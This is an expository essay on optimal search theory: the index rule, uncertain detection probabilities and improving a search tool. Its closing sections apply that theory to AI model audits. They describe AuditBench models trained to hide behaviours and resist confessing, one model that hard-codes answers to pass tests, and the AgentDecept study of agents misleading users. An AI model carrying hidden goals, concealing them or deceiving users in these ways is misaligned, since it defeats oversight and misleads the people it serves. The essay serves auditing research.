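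In the two-cell example, three looks in each cell find the target with probability 0.875 in any order. If they don't find it, alternating between cells takes $6 + 5s$ units of time, while finishing one cell before starting the other takes $6 + s$. The result doesn't apply to expected cost, because a plan with a finite expected cost has to keep returning to both cells.

With this result, the problem has three parts. The robot has to choose which points to visit, find the shortest route through them, and divide the remaining time between looks. The last part is the budget problem without travel, so the earlier dynamic programming method solves it. Choosing the points is harder, and Chakraborty and colleagues give methods for two special cases:

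- If the robot has to visit its chosen points in a given order, dynamic programming can choose the points and the looks together. Travel times have to be rounded, which may put the plan slightly over budget.
- If all points have the same prior, detection probability and cost, the best plan divides the looks almost equally, so that no two visited points differ by more than one look. A fast method can then match the best possible detection probability if the robot may exceed its budget by a small percentage, however small.

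For the general problem, they first find an approximately shortest route through all the points, then use the first method to choose which points on it to search and how often. They tested this on 890 problems against an exact solver limited to 300 seconds, which found a proven best plan for 556 of them. The route-based method consistently came within 5% of the best known upper bound in much less time.

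They also tested a greedy rule that resembles the index rule with travel included. At each step the robot goes to the point with the highest probability per unit of travel and search time. This was the fastest method, but its plans were far from the best bound.

That result is probably a good reason to be cautious about greedy routes, but it is weaker evidence about the index. The published pseudocode multiplies each point's probability by its overlook probability, whereas the index uses the detection probability. If the code does the same, it ranks points higher when a look is more likely to fail. The overlook probabilities also came from a Dirichlet distribution, so they add up to one and would average about 0.03 across 30 points. Most looks would then be nearly perfect, and the tests would mainly measure the choice of route.

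### A robot that keeps the index rule

*Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar greedy rule in a robot that looks for household objects. The robot first makes several trips around a building and records what its camera sees. When someone later asks for an object, such as a straw hat, a program called ECROM estimates how often that object has been on each small patch of table, shelf or other surface. These estimates are the search's priors.

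The robot then chooses among camera positions. If $b_j$ is the current weight of patch $j$, $v_j$ the fraction of it that a position reveals, and $d$ the distance to that position, the robot goes where

$$\frac{\sum_j b_j v_j}{d + d_0}$$

is highest. The constant $d_0$, set to 3 metres in the simulations, represents the cost of the look itself. After a failed look, the simulated robot multiplies the weight of each patch by $1 - q v_j$, rescales the weights, and calculates the ratio again from its new position. A failure therefore counts heavily against patches that were in full view and not at all against hidden ones.

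Wang and colleagues use the exchange argument to prove that this order would be optimal in a simplified problem with fixed costs and separate looks. They then list four ways in which the robot's task departs from it:

- An object can be close enough to several neighbouring patches to count as present on all of them, so the weights aren't probabilities of separate locations.
- The cost of a look depends on the robot's current position.
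- One camera position shows several patches, so a failed look there also changes the value of other positions.
- Any apparent sighting needs to be verified, and a false alarm uses up effort without ending the search.

They therefore treat the rule as a heuristic and leave a planner that optimises the whole route to future work.

In simulations of ten homes, the robot could travel up to 120 metres to find each object. ECROM found 68.8% of the objects that were present, compared with 62.5% for the best competing memory and 28.9% for a robot with no memory that treated all surfaces as equally likely. Over all 150 trials, including 22 in which the object was absent, ECROM succeeded in 58.7% and the best competitor in 53.3%. The 95% interval for this difference includes zero, so the advantage could be due to chance.

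They also tested a physical robot on an office floor of about 500 square metres, with five objects in three placements each:

| Method | Objects found | Average travel | Average positions inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECROM | 14 of 15 | 19.4 m | 4.7 |
| Filter predicting where objects remain or reappear | 11 of 15 | 29.5 m | 8.9 |
| Count of past detections | 10 of 15 | 29.1 m | 9.3 |

All the methods used the same rule to choose the next position, so these gains come from better priors. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the rule with a planner that considers the whole route, so the results can't show how much the robot loses by being greedy. They show that a robot can search a real building successfully with the rule, even though its assumptions fail in four ways. The simulated robot had no rule for abandoning a search that was no longer worthwhile, and with ECROM it used all 120 metres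 in every trial in which the object was absent.

### Practical rules for reducing switching

The easiest improvement is to choose the order with the fewest moves whenever cells tie. In the two-cell example, this saves one switching cost on average without adding to the cost of the looks.

Near-ties should be handled the same way. In the earlier three-cell example, swapping the fourth and fifth looks gives the order C, B, A, A, B, C. This adds 0.006 to the expected cost of the looks but reduces the expected number of moves by 0.543, so the swap is worthwhile if a move costs more than about 0.011, or roughly 1% of the cost of a look in C.

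For larger switching costs, the searcher can compare runs of looks, as with the block index. In the two-cell example, a searcher who adds the cost of only one move to each run in the other cell leaves too early, because they ignore the likely cost of coming back. When a move costs just under 1, this searcher moves after one failed look and has an expected cost of about 5.0, 11% above the best plan.

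Kikuta's condition for a detour suggests adding the cost of both moves. The searcher then stays in the current cell until its next look has a lower ratio than

$$\max_{n \ge 1} \frac{\text{probability of finding the target in the next } n \text{ looks elsewhere}}{2s + \text{cost of those looks}}.$$

In the two-cell example, the resulting plan is never more than about 4% above the best, whatever the switching cost. The method is only a heuristic, because the searcher may find the target before returning or may go on to a third cell.

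A short look-ahead can correct some of the remaining errors. The searcher follows a simple plan but, before each move, checks whether one more look in the current cell would lower the expected cost of the whole search. Suppose $s = 1$ and the plan is to move as soon as the current cell has had more failures than the other. This gives the order 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, ..., with an expected cost of 5.0. If the searcher instead looks in cell 1 again after the first failure and then returns to the rule, the order becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, ..., and the expected cost falls to 4.625, so the searcher should stay in cell 1 for the second look.

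After a second failure, staying and moving have the same expected cost, so the searcher can move. Repeating the test after each failure and moving when there is a tie gives the best plan, which is two looks in cell 1 followed by alternating blocks of four, with an expected cost of 4.5. For switching costs between 1 and 1.375, the same test makes the searcher stay slightly too long. Starting from a simple plan with longer blocks avoids this.

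## Unknown detection probabilities

So far the searcher has known how often a look in each cell finds a target that is there. With a new tool or in an unfamiliar place, they may know only a range of plausible values. Suppose that a cell's detection probability $q$ stays the same throughout the search, and that the searcher can describe their uncertainty about it with a probability distribution that doesn't depend on where the target is. The index rule still works, with one change.

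If the searcher knew $q_i$, the $j$th look in cell $i$ would find the target with probability $p_i q_i(1-q_i)^{j-1}$, judged from the start. Since they don't, they average this over the possible values of $q_i$:

$$\pi_{ij} = p_i\,E\left[q_i(1-q_i)^{j-1}\right].$$

For any value of $q_i$ between 0 and 1, the expression in brackets never rises with $j$, so its average never rises either. If every look in a cell costs the same, the ratio $\pi_{ij}/c_i$ never rises from one look to the next. Black's picture and Kadane's threshold both require this condition, so the searcher can rank the looks by $\pi_{ij}/c_i$ and proceed as before.

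Each failed look makes a low value of $q_i$ more likely, but the searcher can still write down the whole plan in advance because the formula already accounts for those failures.

Uncertainty about the prior is easier to handle. The probability of success is proportional to $p_i$, so the searcher only needs the average value of $p_i$. This simplification requires a single target. Assaf and Zamir (1985) found in *Optimal Sequential Search* that, with several hidden objects, even a little uncertainty about the priors can make the best strategy very different from the classical one.

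### Why the average detection probability isn't enough

It is tempting to put the average value of $q$ into the original index. This gives the right probability for the first look in a cell but not for later ones. Suppose $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the target is in the cell, successive looks find it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2},\ \frac{1}{6},\ \frac{1}{12},\ \frac{1}{20},\ \frac{1}{30}, \ldots$$

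or $1/(j(j+1))$ for the $j$th look. If $q$ were exactly one half, the probabilities would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The second look is worth less when $q$ is uncertain, because a miss suggests that the tool is poor. The fifth is worth more, because a poor tool could easily have missed the target four times. A searcher who uses the average therefore repeats looks too readily at first and later gives up on the cell too much.

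Both mistakes appear in a search of two cells where every look costs 1. Cell A has a prior of 0.6 and a completely unknown $q$, as above. Cell B has a prior of 0.4 and a known $q$ of 0.3.

| | Using the average $q$ for A | Using the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| First three looks | A, A, B | A, B, A |
| Chance of success within two looks | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Looks in A out of the first 30 | 11 | 18 |
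| Chance of failure after 30 looks | 5.0% | 3.7% |

The searcher who uses the average needs 43 looks to do as well as the other searcher does in 30. They are also overconfident, because they calculate a 0.07% chance that all 30 looks fail, which is about one-seventieth of the true figure.

When $q$ is completely unknown, the expected number of looks needed to find a target in the cell is the average of $1/q$, which is infinite because $q$ may be very small. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between plans. When all looks cost the same, the rule still gives the highest probability of success for any number of looks. A plan with a finite expected cost exists exactly when the average of $1/q$ is finite in every cell. Tatsuno and Kisi make the equivalent assumption about their sensor.

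### The Beta formula

A convenient way to describe an unknown probability is a *Beta distribution*, which has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its average is $a/(a+b)$, and the larger the parameters, the less uncertain the searcher is. If $q$ has this distribution, the index after $m$ failed looks in the cell is

$$\frac{p}{c}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\prod_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+k}{a+b+1+k}.$$

Each failure multiplies the index by the next factor in the product. This factor was always $r$ in the original rule, but here it starts at $b/(a+b+1)$ and rises towards 1, so each failure reduces the index by a smaller proportion than the one before.

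If the searcher can test the tool on targets in known positions, the results determine the parameters. A searcher with no idea of $q$ starts with $a = b = 1$, which makes every value equally likely. If the tool then finds the target in $s$ of $n$ trials, $a$ becomes $1+s$ and $b$ becomes $1+n-s$. The expected number of looks needed in the right cell is then $(n+1)/s$, which is finite once the tool has succeeded at least once.

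The next table shows the probability that each look finds a target that is in the cell. The average of $q$ is one half in every column.

| Look | $q$ known to be 1/2 | Five finds in ten trials | No trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| All of the first ten looks miss | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.1% |

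After ten trials, the first few looks are almost the same as with a known $q$, but the difference is still large in a long search, where the chance of missing the target ten times is almost nine times the value calculated from the average $q$.

Uncertainty about the detection probabilities also means that the priors can affect each cell's long-run share of looks. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and a known $q$ of one half in both cells, the first cell stays about two looks ahead of the second. If $q$ is completely unknown in both cells, the first cell gets about twice as many looks as the second, however long the search lasts.

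Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, solved a version of this problem with finely divisible effort. The sensor's *sweep width*, a measure of its detection capability, is fixed but unknown. When the target is most likely to be near a central point, the search starts there and spreads outwards. They claimed that greater uncertainty about sweep width makes the search spread more slowly. A later note, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, showed that this is true only after the search has failed for some time. Before then, greater uncertainty makes the search spread faster, just as uncertainty in the two-cell example means the searcher should leave A after one look instead of two.

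### One unknown shared by every cell

Often the searcher uses the same tool everywhere, so a single unknown $q$ applies to all the cells. Failures in one cell then lower the searcher's overall estimate of $q$, but they don't change the index of any other cell. A look in cell 2 can succeed only if the target is there. If it is, every look in cell 1 was bound to fail whatever the value of $q$, so those failures give no information about $q$.

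Suppose two cells are equally likely to hold the target and share an unknown detection probability $q$, with a uniform prior on [0, 1]. After one failed look in cell 1, the probabilities are 1/3 for cell 1 and 2/3 for cell 2. The average value of $q$ is now 1/3 if the target is in cell 1 but still 1/2 if it is in cell 2, so the overall average has fallen from 1/2 to 4/9. A look in cell 2 would succeed with probability 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.33. Multiplying 2/3 by the overall average of 4/9 gives 0.30, which is wrong because the target's location and $q$ are no longer independent.

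The search for Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, involved a shared unknown of this kind. According to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), each of the aircraft's two flight recorders had an underwater beacon, and ships listened for 31 days without detecting either one. Either the ships had been in the wrong place or the beacons weren't working. The analysts gave the French investigators one probability map that assumed working beacons and another that assumed failed ones. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), one of the analysts agreed that a single joint distribution over the location and the state of the beacons would have been better.

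As an example with invented numbers, suppose the wreck is in the searched zone with probability 0.6, the beacons work with probability 0.7, and the ships would detect working beacons in that zone 90% of the time. After a failed search, someone who assumes the beacons work would lower the probability that the wreck is in the zone to 0.13, while someone who assumes they failed would leave it at 0.6. Treating both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons as uncertain gives 0.36, and raises the probability that the beacons failed from 0.30 to 0.48.

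After one failed search, using the average detection probability of 0.63 gives the same answer as the joint calculation. If the ships repeat the search and fail again, using the average lowers the zone's probability to 0.17, but the correct value is 0.32. The second search adds little information because beacons that were silent during the first search would still be silent.

### Detection probabilities that vary at random

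The detection probability may also change unpredictably from one look to the next. Hall (1976) modelled the chance that the $j$th look in cell $i$ misses a target there as a random variable $\alpha_{ij}$, and found conditions on the joint distribution of these variables under which a version of the index rule minimises expected cost. Hall assumed that the variables in different cells were independent. In *Strongly Optimal Policies in Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, Hall (1977) allowed the variables to depend on one another and assumed that the searcher knows their joint distribution. If the variables also satisfy a monotonicity condition, a searcher who looks only one step ahead maximises the probability of finding the target within a fixed number of looks.

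Random overlook probabilities can describe two different situations. In one, the searcher never observes the values of $\alpha_{ij}$. Each look's chance of success, judged from the start, is then an ordinary number,

$$\pi_{ij} = p_i\,E\left[\alpha_{i1}\alpha_{i2}\cdots\alpha_{i,j-1}(1-\alpha_{ij})\right],$$

and the problem is of the kind Wegener studied in *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities*. The index rule is optimal if $\pi_{ij}/c_i$ never rises from one look to the next. If it does rise, the searcher has to compare blocks of looks.

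By this formula, the average overlook probability gives exactly the right index if the probability takes a new, independent value for every look, because the average of the product then equals the product of the averages. The error in the earlier examples arose because the same unknown value applied to every look. A diver can therefore use the average when visibility changes independently from day to day, but not when the sonar might be faulty, because a fault would affect every look.

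In the other situation, the searcher observes how good each look was. Suppose the water in a cell is either clear, with a $q$ of 0.9, or murky, with a $q$ of 0.3, and the diver finds out which on the first dive. The chance that the first dive fails and the second finds the target is $0.09p$ in clear water and $0.21p$ in murky water. A diver who can't judge the water has to use the average, $0.15p$, in both cases.

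The best second look now depends on what the diver sees on the first, so a fixed list of looks is no longer enough. If the cells are independent, this is still a bandit problem, and the Gittins index applies. The one-look index is enough if the ratio of probability to cost can't rise, whatever the diver observes. If murky water in one cell suggests murky water in the next, an observation changes the value of cells that the diver hasn't visited. The standard bandit model doesn't allow this, so the proof for the Gittins index no longer applies.

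### When the searcher has the wrong distribution

The detection probability may depend on where the target is. Suppose someone has lost an object that is equally likely to be small or large. A look in the right place finds a small object with probability 0.2 and a large one with probability 0.8. Small objects are always in the drawer, while a large one is in the drawer a quarter of the time and otherwise in the wardrobe. The drawer therefore has a prior of 0.625, and the average $q$ is 0.5.

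A searcher who uses this average starts with the drawer, since 0.625 × 0.5 is greater than 0.375 × 0.5, but this is the wrong place to start. An object in the drawer is probably small, so the average $q$ there is only 0.32, and the first look succeeds with probability 0.20. The wardrobe can hold only a large object, so a look there succeeds with probability 0.375 × 0.8, or 0.30. The searcher can correct the ranking by using, for each cell, the distribution of $q$ conditional on the target being there. With these distributions, the index rule is still optimal even though $q$ depends on location.

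The searcher may also choose a distribution for $q$ that leaves out an important possibility, such as the tool being unable to detect the target at all in a certain cell. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and otherwise $q$ is one half. After ten failed looks, the cell's weight is about 10.1% of what it was, and no number of further looks can bring it below 10%. A searcher who used the average $q$ of 0.45 would calculate that the weight had fallen to 0.25%. A Beta distribution fitted to test results from other conditions would also leave out this possibility, because it gives no probability to a $q$ of exactly zero.

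### Testing the tool on planted targets

Testing a tool on planted targets takes time that the searcher could spend looking. The test is worthwhile only if its result is likely to change what the searcher does. Suppose cell A has a prior of 0.6, and its $q$ is either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Cell B has a prior of 0.4 and a known $q$ of 0.5. All looks cost the same, and a test would reveal the exact value of $q$ in A.

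With one look, the searcher would choose A and succeed with probability 0.30. If a test reveals a bad tool, they can switch to B, which raises the overall probability to 0.37. With six looks, the test raises the probability only from 0.731 to 0.741, because early failures in A already lead the searcher to spread their looks well. A seventh look instead of the test would raise it to 0.756, so the test isn't worthwhile if it takes as much effort as a look.

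The test has more effect on what the searcher should conclude from a failure. The chance that the best six looks all fail is 3% if the tool in A turns out to be good and 49% if it turns out to be bad, so a searcher deciding whether to give up needs to know which case applies.

Kishi and Tatsuno (1981), in *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, proposed running such tests during the search. The searcher scatters "dummies" over the area before starting and uses the number found to help estimate how good the sensor is. Tatsuno and Kisi worked out when to stop. In their model, the dummies give the same signal as the target. Whenever the searcher finds a dummy, they put it back and lose track of its position, so finds continue at a steady average rate.

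The stopping rule sets a deadline for each possible number of dummies found. If the searcher has found many, the sensor is probably good and would probably have found the target by now if it were there, so the deadline is earlier than if they had found few. The rule is optimal if the deadline never gets later as the number of dummies found increases.

The table gives expected search times for an object that is in the area with probability 0.5.

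| Required probability of detection | Expected time without dummies | Expected time with dummies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4357 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 0.4862 | 2.92 | 2.19 |
| 0.4930 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| 0.4993 | 13.26 | 4.27 |

The dummies help most in a thorough search, and they help less when the searcher knows more about the sensor at the start. With half the variance relative to the squared mean, one dummy reduces the expected time from 1.59 to 1.20 at a required probability of 0.4977. These times leave out the work of placing the dummies and putting them back, so the real saving would be smaller. The method also depends on the dummies being as hard to find as the target. Similarly, an auditor who tests a tool on planted behaviours assumes that they are as hard to find as real ones.

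More recent work on learning during a search mostly concerns unknowns other than detection probabilities. Lidbetter's 2025 review still defines the standard problem with a given detection probability for each box. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Gagnon and Beltrame, 2026) describes a team of drones that learns where a missing person is. Each drone draws a random value for every nearby cell from its current beliefs and flies to the cell with the highest value. The drones then share what they observed, update their beliefs and draw again. Because the draws are random, the drones visit uncertain cells often enough to learn about those too.

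*Finding the bandit in a graph* (2018) studies a searcher who has to learn both the distribution of hiding places and the costs of looking. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) comes closer to the case of an unknown $q$. Its searcher knows what the signal from an empty location looks like but not what the target's looks like. A search with the same overlook probability everywhere is a special case, in which empty locations never give a signal and the target sometimes gives none. The scheme is designed to be efficient as the allowed probability of error approaches zero, rather than to minimise the cost of one search.

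A single search without false alarms gives little direct evidence about $q$, because the searcher sees only failures until the first success ends the search. The index already accounts for those failures. To learn more about $q$, the searcher needs planted targets or many similar searches.

### Improving the tool before using it

The searcher may be able to raise $q$ as well as measure it, for example by cutting the grass before looking for a lost golf ball. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, studied a searcher who has a fixed time $T$ to divide between improving detection and searching. Improvement work in a box raises its detection rate by a known amount, so only the object's location is uncertain.

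Nakai proved that there is an optimal plan in which the searcher does all the improvement before any searching. Suppose the searcher searches for a minute and later spends a minute on improvement. Swapping the two leaves the total time for each unchanged, and the search benefits from the better detection rate. Delaying the search does no harm because only success by the deadline counts. The searcher should never improve a box they don't intend to search.

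With one box, the problem is to choose the improvement time $G$ that maximises the detection rate multiplied by the remaining time. If the rate starts at $b$ and rises by $a$ for each unit of improvement, the searcher maximises

$$(b + aG)(T - G), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad G = \frac{1}{2}\left(T - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

if $T$ is greater than $b/a$. With less time than that, they should start searching immediately.

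Nakai also worked out an example with two equally likely boxes. The detection rate in box 1 starts at 1 and rises by 3 per unit of improvement, while in box 2 it starts at 2 and rises by 2.

| Total time | Improving box 1 | Improving box 2 | Searching box 1 | Searching box 2 | Chance of success | Chance without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.431 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
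| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.481 |
| 1.0 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.419 | 0.495 | 0.519 | 0.515 |
| 3.0 | 0.663 | 0.170 | 0.997 | 1.170 | 0.942 | 0.872 |

Improvement makes almost no difference up to a total time of 1, but with a total time of 3 it cuts the chance of failure by more than half.

When the total time rises from 0.9 to 1.0, the best plan spends slightly less time searching box 2. The searcher has to know the deadline in advance here, because a later deadline can change how much early time should go into improvement.

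The result doesn't carry over to a searcher who wants to minimise the expected time. Nakai remarks that improving first no longer seems optimal, because it delays searches that might find the object early. In the example, the searcher also can't keep the totals matched to the best plan for each successive deadline, because that would require taking back time already spent on box 2. Nakai derived conditions that a plan minimising the expected time must meet, but no general method for finding one.

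### The searcher's probability and the true one

All these plans are optimal only under the searcher's own probabilities, and the true detection probability may differ from the one the searcher calculates. Hong (2025) showed in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* that under mild conditions there is always a different prior whose best plan gives a higher true detection probability at every moment.

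Hong's simplest example has two cells. The searcher can divide effort between them freely, and $y$ units of effort in the right cell find the target with probability $1 - e^{-y}$. The target is in cell 1, to which the searcher gives a prior of $p$, at least one half. Once there is enough effort $E$ to search both cells, the true detection probability of the best plan is

$$1 - e^{-E/2}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

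This rises with $p$, so a searcher who was more confident in cell 1 would always have done better. A follow-up paper, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, compares the best plan for a prior of 2/3 with the best plan for a prior of 4/5, which puts more effort into cell 1. With 4 units of effort, the probabilities are as follows.

| Plan | Detection probability if the prior of 2/3 is used | If the target is in cell 1 | If the target is in cell 2 |
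|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a prior of 2/3 | 0.872 | 0.904 | 0.809 |
| Best for a prior of 4/5 | 0.865 | 0.932 | 0.729 |

The second plan does better only because the target is in cell 1. If the target is in cell 2, the same plan does worse by a larger amount. The searcher cannot know which column applies, so the result is no reason to change plans.

In 2025 Hong described finding a plan that always maximises the true detection probability as an important unsolved problem. The follow-up shows that the problem has no usable solution, because the only such plan puts all the effort into the target's actual location, which the searcher doesn't know. Hong concludes that this isn't a drawback of the standard method.

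The follow-up also considers two analysts who disagree. One puts the probability that the target is in cell 1 at 0.99 and the other at 0.17, and the searcher trusts the first three times as much. Averaging their priors gives 0.785. The searcher could instead work out the best plan for each analyst and average the two plans. With 6 units of effort and the same detection function as before, averaging the plans rather than the priors reduces the chance of missing a target in cell 1 from 2.6% to 1.1%, but raises the chance of missing one in cell 2 from 9.5% to 22.9%. This is because averaging the plans amounts to using a prior of about 0.95 for cell 1, which shifts effort to that cell.

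Hong assumes throughout that the searcher knows the detection function, either from physics or from repeated tests. If the assumed function is wrong, the calculated detection probability can be misleading even when the location prior is right. For example, the searcher who expected to fail 0.07% of the time actually failed 5% of the time.

In a long enough search, the choice of prior matters less. The follow-up proves that the true detection probability of the best plan approaches 1 as the effort grows, provided that the prior doesn't exclude the target's actual location and that enough effort there would eventually find the target. Hong cites the initial search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 as a case where the first condition failed. The second fails whenever there is a chance that the tool can't detect the target at all, because more looks with the same tool can't remove that chance.

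## Estimating priors, detection probabilities and costs for a model audit

To use the index rule, an auditor needs a prior, a detection probability and a cost for every option. Earlier versions of the model and past cases provide evidence about the priors, planted behaviours provide evidence about the detection probabilities, and records of time and spending give the costs.

Detection probabilities need the most care because, as Black's evenly spaced points showed, an error in them does more harm with every further look.

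### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 test models for measuring how well auditing tools work. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and withholding information from users who might harm animals.

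Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. "Transcript" models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. "Document" models learned from 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional model that has the behaviour. When asked, document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%. Each model therefore also received one of two kinds of training against confession. One kind used only cleaned-up answers, and the other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

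An AI agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each one. The agent could chat with the audited model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), not counting tool outputs, it had to name ten candidate behaviours. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per audited model, each of the 13 set-ups had 896 runs.

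In search terms, one look is a complete run of the agent, and the success rate estimates $q$ for that agent and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
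| Summaries of automated test conversations (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the audited model's answer. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. Steering adds a fixed vector to the audited model's activations to push its answers in some direction.

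These rates are averages over very different models. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document models. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% means it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript models.

The behaviours differ just as much. Each row below covers either all four models with a behaviour or a single model.

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | With another tool |
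|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare, four models | 60 of 64 | Petri: 37 of 64 |
| Defer-To-Users, four models | 17 of 64 | Petri: 41 of 64 |
| Anti-AI-Regulation, one model | 1 of 16 | Sparse autoencoder: 8 of 16; activation oracle: 14 of 16 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The regulation model was hard to catch in ordinary conversation because it expresses scepticism of AI rules only when discussing specific legislation. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features about AI governance and then asked about policy until the bias appeared. Two tools that don't use the model's internals, prefilling and text completion with the helper, did just as well, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

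Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate. The exact 95% intervals for the true success rate on this model are 0.2% to 30% for chat, 25% to 75% for the sparse autoencoder and 62% to 98% for the activation oracle. Both tools are clearly better than chat on this model, but the data don't show which tool is better. The rates may also be slightly too high, because this was one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools.

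Of the two interpretability tools, the sparse autoencoder reads only layer 50 and the oracle reads only layer 40, so their success rates can't be used as detection probabilities for other layers.

### Why the average can't be compounded

Suppose an auditor runs the chat-only agent several times on one model, and every run fails. Some hidden behaviours are much easier to find than others, so the auditor can't calculate the probability of this result by raising the average failure rate to the power of the number of runs, which would be correct if every behaviour were equally easy to find.

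If a model is equally likely to have the Animal Welfare behaviour (success rate 0.94) or the Defer-To-Users behaviour (success rate 0.27), the average success rate is 0.60.

| Failed runs | Probability using the average rate | Probability using both rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 4.2% |

After four failures, the behaviour is almost certainly Defer-To-Users, and a fifth run has about a 0.27 chance of success, not 0.60. The true chance of repeated failure is probably higher still, because the four models with each behaviour also differ from one another.

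The regulation model is a more extreme case. If $q$ is 1/16 for this model, the probability that ten chat-only runs all fail is 52%. Using the benchmark average of 35.5% for $q$ would give 1.2%.

The Beta formula covers this case, in which $q$ is fixed for each model but unknown to the auditor. The best tool's rates on document and transcript models, about 0.85 and 0.31, have the same average and spread as a Beta distribution with $a$ near 1.4 and $b$ near 1.0. With this distribution, one failed run lowers the chance that the next succeeds from 58% to 41%.

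The auditor can also switch tools after a failed run. On Animal Welfare and Defer-To-Users together, chat alone succeeded in 77 runs and Petri in 78, out of 128 each. If runs are independent given the behaviour, two chat-only runs would find it about 73% of the time, and one run with each tool about 86%. Two Petri runs would reach about 85% on these two behaviours, but Petri did worse than chat across the whole benchmark.

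To estimate this spread, an auditor needs many different planted behaviours. If the 896 runs were independent, the standard error of the 35.5% average would be 1.6 percentage points. But if success rates for the 14 behaviours have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average for behaviours in general is about 8 points, and more runs on the same models would hardly reduce it.

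### Ten runs on the same model

In July 2025, Anthropic described an investigator agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on a model trained to keep a goal secret, a goal that three of four human teams had found in an earlier exercise. The agent succeeded in 13% of single runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and an outer agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

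In reading-group notes on this work, Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, puts the number of reports given to the outer agent at ten. If so, the chance that at least one report is correct should be

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75,$$

assuming that the runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success. The observed 42% is what about four such runs would give.

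This gap probably arose because the outer agent often failed to recognise a correct report among the wrong ones. If 75% of the sets of ten contained a correct report, the outer agent succeeded with at most 56% of those sets, and with fewer if it sometimes found the goal when no report had. Differences in difficulty between models can't explain the gap, because every run investigated the same model. Anthropic found that single runs tend to fixate on early hypotheses, but the 13% already includes those failures.

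This explanation depends on a number from secondary notes, and on the 13% applying to the same kind of runs that the outer agent received. If there were five reports, we would expect 50% assuming independence, and most of the gap would disappear. Anthropic used this model while developing the agents, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

In the standard search problem, a successful look ends the search. An auditing agent returns a list of suspicions that somebody still has to check, so in a real audit the detection probability $q$ has to include the chance that someone recognises the right guess. AuditBench avoids this difficulty by using a judge that is given the answer and counts a success if any of ten guesses is correct.

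$q$ also depends on how well the auditor uses the tool. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered agents text completion without the helper, the agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed that the model was writing fixed answers to pass the tests. A test of the tool's output alone would have counted those features as useful evidence. An auditor should therefore estimate $q$ with the same people or agents who will do the audit, under the same time limit.

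### Why AUROC is not a detection probability

Many studies of probes report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples across all thresholds, but an auditor must choose one threshold to get a detection probability.

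Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give results of both kinds in *AgentDecept*. They studied AI agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning an online purchase, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken file. A language model judged from a log of each agent's actions whether the agent's report misled the user. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its layer-27 activations.

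The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, and a combined detector for false claims, concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943. The table shows how many deceptive runs they detected at three thresholds.

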